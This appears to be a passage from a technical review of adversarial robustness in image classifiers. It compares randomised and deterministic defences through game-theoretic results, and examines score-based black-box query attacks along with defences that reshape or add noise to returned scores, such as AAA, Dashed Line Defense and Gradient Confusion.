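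A fixed seed is still useful for testing. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial examples against the handwritten-digit version of the generative classifier, and each one worked on about 90% of runs. When they fixed the seed, which did not affect the classifier's accuracy, the attack succeeded every time, so the earlier failures had come from chance rather than from any remaining robustness.

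## Can a randomised classifier beat every deterministic one in theory?

Fixing the seed of a randomised defence gives only one deterministic alternative to compare it with, but a defender who gives up randomness could choose any deterministic classifier, including one of a quite different design. Game theory provides a way to compare the best randomised classifier with the best deterministic one, regardless of how good current training methods and attacks are.

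### The game and a coin toss

The defender moves first and publishes a mixture, which is a list of classifiers with a probability for each. The attacker studies the list and the probabilities, then changes each input by up to ε. Only then does the defender draw one classifier from the list to give the answer. The attacker wants as many wrong answers as possible and the defender wants as few, so this is a zero-sum game. The adversarial risk of a mixture μ is

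R(μ) = average over inputs (x, y) of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ), with f drawn from μ

Robust accuracy is one minus this risk. The maximum stands outside the probability because the attacker has to settle on δ before the draw.

Suppose two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, both label a positive input correctly. Moving the input left fools f₁ and moving it right fools f₂, but no change within the budget fools both. Either classifier alone has a risk of 1 on this input, because the attacker knows which way to move it. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, any move works at most half the time, and the risk falls to 1/2.

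Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, name this situation after matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They also give an extreme case with infinitely many classifiers. Each classifier's boundary is a straight line that touches a circle of radius ε around the input at a different point. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the input to the point where its line touches the circle, but can never fool two at once. Each classifier alone therefore has a risk of 1, but an even mixture of all of them has a risk of 0.

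### A theorem in favour of randomness

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that for every deterministic classifier there is a randomised mixture of classifiers that scores better against its own strongest attack. The theorem applies to two-class problems and an attacker who does not randomise. The attacker's score is the share of wrong answers minus a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each input moved. In another version, the penalty depends on how far the input is moved. Pinot and colleagues justify the penalty as a limit on the attacker's queries or a wish to avoid detection.

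The proof starts with any classifier h₁ and the best attack on it. The best classifier for the attacked data is h₂. The randomised classifier uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α, where α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ.

With λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8, an attack that fools only h₁ now gives the attacker a net gain of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, down from 0.7 when h₁ was the only classifier. The mixture also has new weak points where only h₂ errs, but the attacker has no reason to attack them because the gain of 0.2 is smaller than the penalty of 0.3.

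This argument depends on the penalty. As λ shrinks towards 0, α must approach 1, and the mixture reduces to h₁. The usual white-box tests do not penalise the attacker for moving an input, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Whether the attacker can also randomise matters less. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proved that an attacker gains nothing by randomising against a published mixture. Randomising helps only an attacker who has to commit before seeing the defender's choice. When both sides can randomise, the game always has an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its own.

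Pinot and colleagues turned their proof into a training method, boosted adversarial training. The resulting classifier uses an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network 20% of the time. The second network is trained on adversarial examples made against the first, with no new attacks made against the second. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, the mixture had 0.55 accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.42 for the adversarially trained network alone. On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 0.40 accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.26 for the single network. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.80 for the mixture and 0.83 for the single network.

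The attack seemed fair. It followed the gradient of the expected loss for 100 steps. Because there were only two networks, it could compute that expectation exactly, without the sampling error that usually weakens EOT.

### An attack that fools one network at a time

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the expected loss is the wrong objective for attacking a randomised ensemble. For example, suppose a mixture picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability, and an attacker may move an input by a distance of up to 1. Moving it at least 0.9 to the right fools the first classifier, and moving it at least 0.9 upwards fools the second. An attacker who follows the average of their gradients moves the input diagonally, which takes it only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 up and fools neither classifier. Moving it a distance of 1 to the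 right would have fooled the mixture half the time.

More thorough optimisation doesn't help the attack, because in this example the diagonal move maximises the expected cross-entropy loss. On one CIFAR-10 mixture, adding ten random restarts to PGD weakened the attack slightly, raising measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the mixture's networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each network, it estimates the shortest path to the decision boundary and shifts the input in that direction, far enough to cross the boundary if it is within reach. It keeps the change only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They proved that ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists for mixtures of two-class linear classifiers that all label the input correctly.

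The table gives robust accuracies for mixtures trained by the method of Pinot and colleagues. The budget is 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Adversarially trained network alone | Mixture, PGD on expected loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
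| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row the mixture is less robust than its first network. Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities, measured robustness with ARC, and always found it best to use the first network alone.

### When a mixture beats its members

A formula from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explains this failure. For each input, they take the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool one classifier at a time, and subtract the largest share that a single perturbation fools. They call the difference the matching penny gap. It is 1/2 in the coin example, since the attacker can fool either classifier but only half the mixture at once. Then

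R(μ) = (average risk of the members) − (average gap over all inputs)

A mixture is therefore never worse than its average member, but it beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference in risk between the average member and the best one. Classifiers with parallel decision boundaries have no gap, because a perturbation that crosses the further boundary also crosses the nearer one.

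Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived the best probabilities for choosing between two classifiers with adversarial risks R₁ and R₂. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool each classifier separately but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. If P is larger than |R₁ − R₂|, the defender should choose each classifier with probability 1/2, which gives a risk of (R₁ + R₂ − P)/2. Otherwise the defender should always use the classifier with the lower risk. Other probabilities can tie with the better of these two options but never beat it.

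Boosted adversarial training fits this rule poorly because its second network has almost no robustness. With ResNet-20 the risks are about 54% and 100%, so P would have to exceed 46%. But P includes only inputs on which the attacker can fool the first network, which are 54% of the total. More than four fifths of those inputs would need to have no single perturbation that fools both networks. The measured result suggests that P was close to zero. Suppose the first network answers 90% of the time, roughly the share Dbouk and Shanbhag used, and the second is always wrong under attack. If P were zero, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.66%, or 41.1%, and its measured accuracy under ARC was 40.71%.

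Two equally robust networks make a better pair. If each has a risk of 50% and P is 10%, choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the risk to 45%, and the risk could fall to 25% if no perturbation fooled both. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider a large P very hard to achieve, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks.

Even networks that resist each other's adversarial examples can share weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that had been trained to have different weaknesses. Each kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the others. If an attacker could fool only one of the three at a time, an even mixture of them would keep roughly two thirds of its accuracy, but the ARC attack reduced its accuracy to 14.88%. A search for a perturbation that fools several of the networks at once often succeeds.

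### Replacing the coin with a threshold

So far the mixture has competed only with its own members. For two classes, a short argument finds a stronger deterministic rival. Let p(x) be the probability that the mixture answers "positive" on x. For any number a from 0 to 1, let hₐ be the fixed classifier that answers "positive" when p(x) > a. Then

∫₀¹ R(hₐ) da = R(μ)

To prove this, take a positive input and let m be the lowest value of p that the attacker can reach within the budget. Against the mixture, the attacker moves the input to a point where p = m and gets a wrong answer with probability 1 − m. Against hₐ, the attacker succeeds if some reachable point has p ≤ a, which means a ≥ m. This is true for a share 1 − m of all thresholds.

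For a negative input, let M be the highest value of p the attacker can reach. The mixture errs with probability M, and the attacker can fool hₐ whenever a < M, which is true for a fraction M of the thresholds. So on every input, the average loss over all thresholds equals the mixture's loss, and averaging over the inputs gives the equation. Since an average can't be lower than every number in it, at least one hₐ has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

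In the coin example, p is 1/2 wherever one classifier errs and 1 everywhere else the attacker can reach. Thresholds below 1/2 give the rule "positive if either classifier outputs positive", which the attacker can't fool, so its risk is 0. Thresholds of at least 1/2 but below 1 give the rule "positive only if both classifiers output positive", which has a risk of 1. The average risk over all thresholds is 1/2, the same as the mixture's, so the first rule has a lower risk than the mixture.

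On a single input, a classifier that always answered "positive" would do as well as a randomised one, so a convincing example needs both classes. Meunier and colleagues argue for randomness with such an example. Half the data are negative and lie at 0 on a line. The other half are positive, split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. Classifier f₁ answers "positive" to the left of −1/2, and f₂ answers "positive" to the right of +1/2.

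Each classifier alone has a risk of 1. The attacker moves the positive points to 0, where both classifiers answer "negative", and moves the negative points to whichever side fools the classifier in use. If a coin toss picks the classifier, the attack on the negative points works only half the time, so the risk falls to 3/4. The threshold rules are again "either" and "both". The "either" rule has a risk of 1. The "both" rule answers "negative" for every input, because f₁ and f₂ never answer "positive" at the same place. It therefore gets all the negative points right and has a risk of 1/2, which is lower than the mixture's. The average risk of the two rules is 3/4, as the equation requires.

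Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove the equation when p is continuous or takes only finitely many values. This covers any mixture of finitely many classifiers, as well as smoothly distributed noise added to the input or weights. In other cases they prove that the average over thresholds is at most the mixture's risk, which gives the same conclusion. Their theorem assumes two classes, an attacker who knows everything except the draw, and a score based on the chance of error in a single attempt. Repeated attempts would favour the fixed classifier further.

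### How both results can be true

Some mixture beats any given fixed classifier under one theorem, while the other theorem guarantees a fixed classifier at least as good as every mixture. The results differ because the theorems assume different attackers. In the coin example, suppose the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.1 for moving an input. The attacker then scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 against the mixture. Against the threshold rules, the attacker scores 0 half the time and 0.9 the other half, or 0.45 on average, so the equation no longer holds. The penalty favours mixtures because it applies in full to each move, even though a move against a mixture has only a chance of succeeding.

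Even without a penalty, a mixture can beat every classifier of a given kind. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an example with one positive input that carries half the weight and three negative inputs that carry a sixth each. No linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an even mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. By the threshold argument, at least one of the "either" and "both" rules must have a risk of at most 1/4. A rule with a risk that low can't be linear here, so the defender has to look beyond linear classifiers to find it.

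Randomising over finitely many classifiers from a set gains nothing if the set already contains such combinations. The exact condition is that the regions its classifiers label positive are closed under union and intersection. The set of all classifiers satisfies this condition, but the set of linear classifiers does not. Networks of one fixed architecture may not satisfy it either, because a rule that combines two of them may require a larger network.

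The threshold rule also takes more computation, because it is a weighted vote and generally has to run all M networks in a mixture, while the randomised classifier runs only one for each query. Finding the best threshold is comparatively easy, since M equally likely networks give only M different rules. For a classifier that adds noise to its input once, the threshold rule is the ideal form of randomised smoothing, with an adjustable threshold instead of a simple majority.

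Mixtures may therefore save computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that BARRE, their later method for training random ensembles, matches the robustness of a leading deterministic ensemble at a fraction of its running time. They also found that one larger adversarially trained network could match that ensemble's robustness with the same computation, so voting over several networks isn't the only deterministic alternative to a mixture.

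### Fixing enough draws in advance

The threshold argument proves that a good rule exists, but applying the rule requires the exact value of p(x), which a defender who adds noise can only estimate. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that avoids this requirement. The defender draws t random versions of the classifier once, keeps them fixed, and answers every query by majority vote among them.

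Suppose that the random classifier has an adversarial risk of r, and choose a margin η between 0 and 1/2. Call an input fragile if some allowed perturbation makes the random classifier err with probability 1/2 − η or more. If |A| is the number of perturbed versions of an input that the attacker can choose from, the theorem asks for

t = (100/η²) · log(|A|/δ)

draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fixed vote then has a risk of at most δ plus the share of fragile inputs, and that share is never more than 2r/(1 − 2η).

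The proof relies on the fact that, for an input that isn't fragile, each perturbed version gets the right answer from a clear majority of possible draws. The chance that most of the t actual draws are wrong on that version shrinks exponentially as t grows. With enough draws, the sum of these chances over all |A| versions is still small, so even an attacker who knows every draw is unlikely to find a version that most of them get wrong.

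The fixed vote can be far better or somewhat worse than the random classifier. If the attacker can make the random classifier err 30% of the time on every input, its risk is 0.3. With η = 0.1, no input is fragile, so the vote's risk is at most δ. But a random classifier with a risk of 0.1 could err 40% of the time on a quarter of the inputs and never on the rest. That quarter is fragile, so the theorem guarantees only that the vote's risk is at most 0.25 plus δ.

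The number of draws is impractical for images. At 8/255, a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 perturbed versions, a number whose natural logarithm is about 8,700. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 87 million draws. The constant of 100 is larger than necessary, but a standard tighter bound would still require more than 400,000. The fixed-seed experiments on randomised smoothing suggest that far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

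Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea by modifying a defence by Dong and Xu, which randomly redraws three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer for each query. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and took a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, the vote kept 63.02% accuracy under PGD, compared with 62.49% for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defence.

The theorem covers fixing the random draws of a classifier that is already trained. The test goes beyond this because each network was trained with its own filters. The absolute figures are doubtful because AutoAttack left 66.96% accuracy, more than the 66.00% left by a single gradient step. The comparison suggests only that fixing the filters did no harm under the same attacks.

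### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a random classifier can beat every deterministic one, even without a penalty and with no limit on the kind of classifier. Nicolás García Trillos and colleagues gave an example in 2023 with three equally likely inputs, each of a different class, at the corners of a triangle. The attacker can move any two of them to a common point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to assign each meeting point to one class, so it can protect only one of the three inputs, and its risk is 2/3. A random classifier can choose between the two possible classes with equal probability at each meeting point, so it is right half the time on every input, and its risk is 1/2.

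*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) extends the triangle example to K classes. Under attack, the best deterministic classifier gets only one input in K right, while the coin-toss classifier gets half right. With ten classes, their accuracies are 10% and 50%.

They also describe five inputs of different classes arranged in a ring, where the attacker can move two inputs to the same point only if they are neighbours. A fixed classifier can't protect two neighbours, so it can protect at most two of the five inputs, and its risk is at least 3/5. The coin toss again has a risk of 1/2. This ring can't exist with only two classes, because neighbours would need opposite labels and five labels can't alternate around a ring.

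In general, finding the best fixed classifier is a packing problem, in which we choose the set of inputs with the largest total weight such that no two conflict. Two inputs conflict if they have different classes and the attacker can move both to the same point. A random classifier can protect each input to a degree q between 0 and 1, as long as the values of q add up to at most 1 for any group of inputs of different classes that the attacker can move to the same point. The advantage of randomness is the difference between the largest total weights the two kinds of classifier can protect, where each input counts for q times its weight.

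For a finite set of inputs, this difference can be positive only if the conflicts contain at least one of three patterns. The first is a group like the triangle, in which any two inputs can be perturbed to the same point but the whole group can't. The second is a ring of five or more inputs, odd in number, in which only neighbours conflict. The third is the reverse of such a ring, in which every pair except neighbours conflicts. Under an ℓ∞ budget the first pattern can't occur, because the regions within reach are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs all share a point, but odd rings still can. With enough classes and dimensions, the difference can be arbitrarily close to 1/2 under either ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

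The patterns are necessary but not sufficient for an advantage, because the weights of the inputs also matter. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that checking whether the advantage reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method is likely to work for every set of inputs.

These examples probably have little to do with the randomised defences measured on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, two photographs conflict only if they have different classes and no pixel value differs by more than 16/255, which must be rare among 60,000 pictures. Where there are no conflicts, some fixed classifier has a risk of 0, which randomness can't improve on. The wider population of photographs may contain more conflicts, because Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked pictures that people recognised as objects of another class. The packing results cover only finite sets of inputs, and the size of the advantage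 for a continuous population is still an open problem.

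## Does the comparison change when the attacker can only query the model?

Most of the tests so far gave the attacker the network's weights. Many models run behind an online service that keeps the weights private and returns only class scores for each submitted picture. The attacker then has to use these scores to work out how to change the picture, so the defender can alter the scores as well as the network.

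### Measuring a slope from outside

An attacker without the weights can measure a derivative by submitting the picture twice, once with a single pixel value slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered. This method is called finite differences. For pixel value i,

gᵢ = ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here h is a small step, eᵢ is a change of 1 in value i alone, and the attacker computes the loss L from the returned scores. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) points out that a full gradient takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for one CIFAR-10 picture. Practical attacks therefore measure slopes for a few values at a time, or in random directions that change every pixel at once. Square Attack does not measure slopes.

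These are all score-based query attacks, which compare the losses from different queries. The loss is often the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the attack succeeds when this margin falls below zero. Such attacks work quickly on an undefended network. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 94.78% to 39.38% within 100 queries and to 0.09% within 2,500.

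### Adding noise to the scores

The score differences these attacks measure are tiny, so a little noise can hide them. Suppose a change to the image lowers a score by 0.001, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score. The difference between two noisy scores then has a standard deviation of 0.014, and a single comparison gives the right direction only about 53% of the time. Repeating both queries k times and averaging the results divides the noise by √k. Reducing the noise to the size of the difference therefore takes 200 repeats of each query, and reducing it to half that size takes 800.

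In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) added noise to the class probabilities returned for 100 ImageNet pictures. Without noise, an attack that measures slopes in random directions succeeded on every picture. Its success rate fell to 73% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, and to 2% at 0.1. The weaker noise did not lower clean accuracy.

Khan and colleagues found that averaging up to 100 samples, the obvious response to noise, did not help an attack that measures one pixel value at a time. They also argued that some error would remain after averaging because the attack takes logarithms of noisy probabilities, but an attacker can avoid most of that error by averaging the probabilities first. The earlier failure was a weakness of the attack, since Park and colleagues later changed its optimiser and found that averaging then worked on handwritten digits and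 CIFAR-10, even against noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The attacker can also take larger steps. If a step ten times as large changes the score by 0.01 instead of 0.001, the attacker needs two repeats instead of 200. But a slope measured over a longer distance approximates the gradient less accurately.

### Adding noise to the picture

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh noise to the image before each query and show that the protection depends on how large the noise is compared with the attacker's step. When both were 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, one gradient-estimating attack on CIFAR-10 almost always succeeded.

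In the same study, with a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 69.9% of CIFAR-10 images without averaging and 87.9% when it averaged ten answers for each point. A gradient-estimating attack needed more queries to benefit from averaging. With ten times the query limit, averaging raised its success rate from 51.6% to 65.8%, but successful attacks took an average of 5,763 queries instead of 1,448. On ImageNet, averaging within the original limit slightly lowered that attack's success rate, because fewer queries were left for taking steps.

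Qin and colleagues offer a proof that noise slows attacks down. *Dashed Line Defense* objects that the proof only sets an upper limit on how badly the attack can perform, so it does not give defenders the guarantee they need that the attack will perform badly.

Input noise also lowers clean accuracy, from 96.60% to 93.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.90% to 73.00% on ImageNet. It worked best on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where it cut Square Attack's success rate from 50.1% to 27.0% and clean accuracy from 89.48% to 87.40%.

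### Reversing the slope

An attacker can remove random noise by repeating queries and averaging the results, but averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every time. Chen and colleagues' defence, adversarial attack on attackers (AAA), introduces such an error. It leaves the network and its predicted class unchanged and alters only the returned scores, so that a step towards an adversarial example looks like a step away from one.

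AAA divides the possible margins into intervals, six units long by default, and reverses the slope inside each one. It returns a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2, so a greedy attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the returned margin rise and rejects the change. Lowering the true margin reduces the returned one only when the true margin crosses into the next interval down. Going from 6.1 to 5.9, for example, changes the returned value from 11.9 to 0.1, but the attacker is then stuck near the top of the lower interval, where further small decreases raise the returned margin again.

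AAA also adjusts the scores so that the network's stated confidence matches its accuracy more closely. This takes a short optimisation over the scores, which raised the time per picture from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, the CIFAR-10 network kept 80.59% accuracy with AAA, compared with 49.15% with input noise and 67.44% for an adversarially trained network. AAA did not reduce accuracy on unattacked pictures.

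An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for higher margins instead of lower ones. Chen and colleagues tried this for 100 queries, and accuracy fell to 57.31%. They then replaced the reversed slopes with a smooth wave that rises and falls within each interval, which kept accuracy above 76% in the same tests. But *Dashed Line Defense* introduces an attack that defeats both versions more thoroughly. It looks for lower margins until 23 attempts in a row fail, then for higher ones until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating in this way.

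### Dashed Line Defense

Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, tries to mislead the attacker in both directions. Each interval of length τ has two branches. If m is the distance of the true margin above the bottom of its interval, the returned distance is one of

upper branch: hτ + (1 − h)·m,  lower branch: hτ − h·m

The lower and upper branches apply on alternating narrow intervals of m. With the default values τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 4.0 falls on the lower branch and is returned as 0.60. Lowering the true margin to 3.9 returns 4.53 from the upper branch, and lowering it to 3.8 returns 0.66 from the lower branch. Both changes are improvements for the attacker but look worse than 0.60, so an attacker looking for lower values gets stuck on the lower branch. An attacker looking for higher values gets stuck on the upper branch in the same way.

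The random version, which chooses the branch afresh for each query, did about as well as the deterministic version in the paper's tests, but none of the attacks tested repeated a query. The deterministic version is the default because an attacker could expose the random one by repeating queries. If each branch is equally likely, the attacker needs three queries on average to see both values, not the five that the paper's formula gives.

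The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a WideResNet-50 originally classified correctly, after 2,500 queries at a budget of 0.05.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Input noise | AAA, reversed slopes | AAA, wave | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switches direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
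| Accepts worse steps half the time | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accepts worse steps less often over time | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 60.9%. However, the attack that produced this figure is weak, since it left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. The defence may have forced the attacker to use an inefficient method, or there may be a better method that the paper did not test.

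The two formulas make a better attack possible. With the default values, the upper branch always returns a distance of at least 1.8 and the lower branch returns at most 1.8. Anyone who knows τ and h can therefore tell which branch applies and recover the true margin. A returned value of 4.53 gives (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9, and 0.60 gives (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0. The standard attack could then proceed as if there were no defence, without any extra queries.

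None of the four attacks in the table does this. A defender could keep τ and h secret, but they stay the same for every query, so an attacker would need to find them only once. The attacker could do this by gradually changing one image into another and noting where the returned margin jumps.

### Gradient Confusion

AAA and Dashed Line Defense work from the scores alone. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also use the network's derivatives. If f is the true gap between the top two probabilities and f̃ is the gap that the attacker sees, their defence looks for returned probabilities p̃ that

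minimise ⟨∇ₓf(x), ∇ₓf̃(x)⟩ subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ 0.5

A negative product would mean that the slope the attacker measures points away from the true one. The defence is deterministic, but it adapts to each query by solving an approximate version of this problem and then making sure the top class stays the same.

The table gives attack success rates within 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, at a budget of 0.05. Random scaling multiplies all raw scores by a random factor between 0.5 and 10. SignHunter and Bandits are other score-based attacks.

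| Defence | Random | Clean accuracy lost | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.38% | 98.97% | 98.03% |
| Input noise | yes | 1 point | 80.52% | 66.49% | 41.47% |
| Output noise | yes | 0.6 points | 64.09% | 38.83% | 47.70% |
| Random scaling | yes | 0 | 47.31% | 21.06% | 25.11% |
| AAA, wave | no | 0.1 points | 43.41% | 32.09% | 38.08% |
| Gradient Confusion | no | 0 | 30.71% | 14.53% | 28.12% |

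Gradient Confusion did best against two of the three attacks. But on an ImageNet vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded 26.74% of the time against AAA and 33.83% against Gradient Confusion. Computing the derivatives adds about 15% to inference time. Gradient Confusion also changes the model's probabilities more than its rivals do. On ImageNet the changes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA. These changes affect users who rely on the stated confidence, and clean accuracy doesn't measure them.

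The measured slopes were less misleading than intended. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the direction exposed to the attacker differed from the undefended one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. A small step taken 27 degrees off still makes 89% of the possible progress, so misdirection of this size doesn't obviously explain the large fall in success rates. Successful runs of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average, which suggests the attack either succeeds almost at once or gets stuck.

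Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer defended by Gradient Confusion. One queried the model ten times at each point and averaged the answers, and it succeeded 24.04% of the time. The other switched direction when progress stalled and succeeded 30.12% of the time, compared with 40.53% against AAA. If the perturbation budget was the same as in the main tests, both did worse against Gradient Confusion than the standard attack, which succeeded 33.83% of the time. Averaging could hardly have helped, since a deterministic defence gives the same answer all ten times. An attack designed to recover the true scores would be a harder test.

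### When the attacker has the weights, or only the label

Reshaped scores give no protection against an attacker who has the weights. The reshaping happens after the network classifies the image, so the attacker can leave it out and run PGD on the bare network. Every adversarial example found this way also fools the defended system, because the reshaping doesn't change the predicted class. For the same reason, examples transferred from another network fool the defended system whenever they fool the bare one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and note that AutoAttack would overestimate AAA's robustness, as it can for other defences that mask gradients.

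An attacker without the weights can also use queries to train a copy of the model. Chen and colleagues tested QueryNet, an attack that does this with three networks. AAA's accuracy was 50.01% after 100 queries under QueryNet, compared with 81.36% under Square Attack.

Some attacks need only the predicted label. They typically start from a picture that the model already assigns to another class, then move it towards the target picture while keeping the predicted label wrong. These attacks usually take thousands of queries, but reshaping the model's scores can't hinder them. Chen and colleagues ran one of these, RamBoAttack, on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. The table gives accuracy after 2,500 queries at several ℓ2 budgets.

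| ℓ2 budget | Square Attack, no defence | Square Attack, AAA | Label-only attack, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.22% | 90.01% | 94.74% |
| 1.5 | 0.31% | 82.38% | 94.10% |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 72.99% | 69.50% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 63.46% | 10.38% |

AAA hardly ever changes the label, so the last column applies almost equally to the network with AAA. At a budget of 2.5, that network's accuracy is therefore about 10% at most, not 63%. At the smaller budgets, the label-only attack had barely begun to work after 2,500 queries, and a longer attack might do much better.

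Since an attacker can always ignore the scores, reshaping them cannot protect a network better than returning only the label. Returning only the label is also deterministic and needs no extra computation, but users lose the confidence scores. The network's protection then depends on its own robustness and the number of queries an attacker can make.
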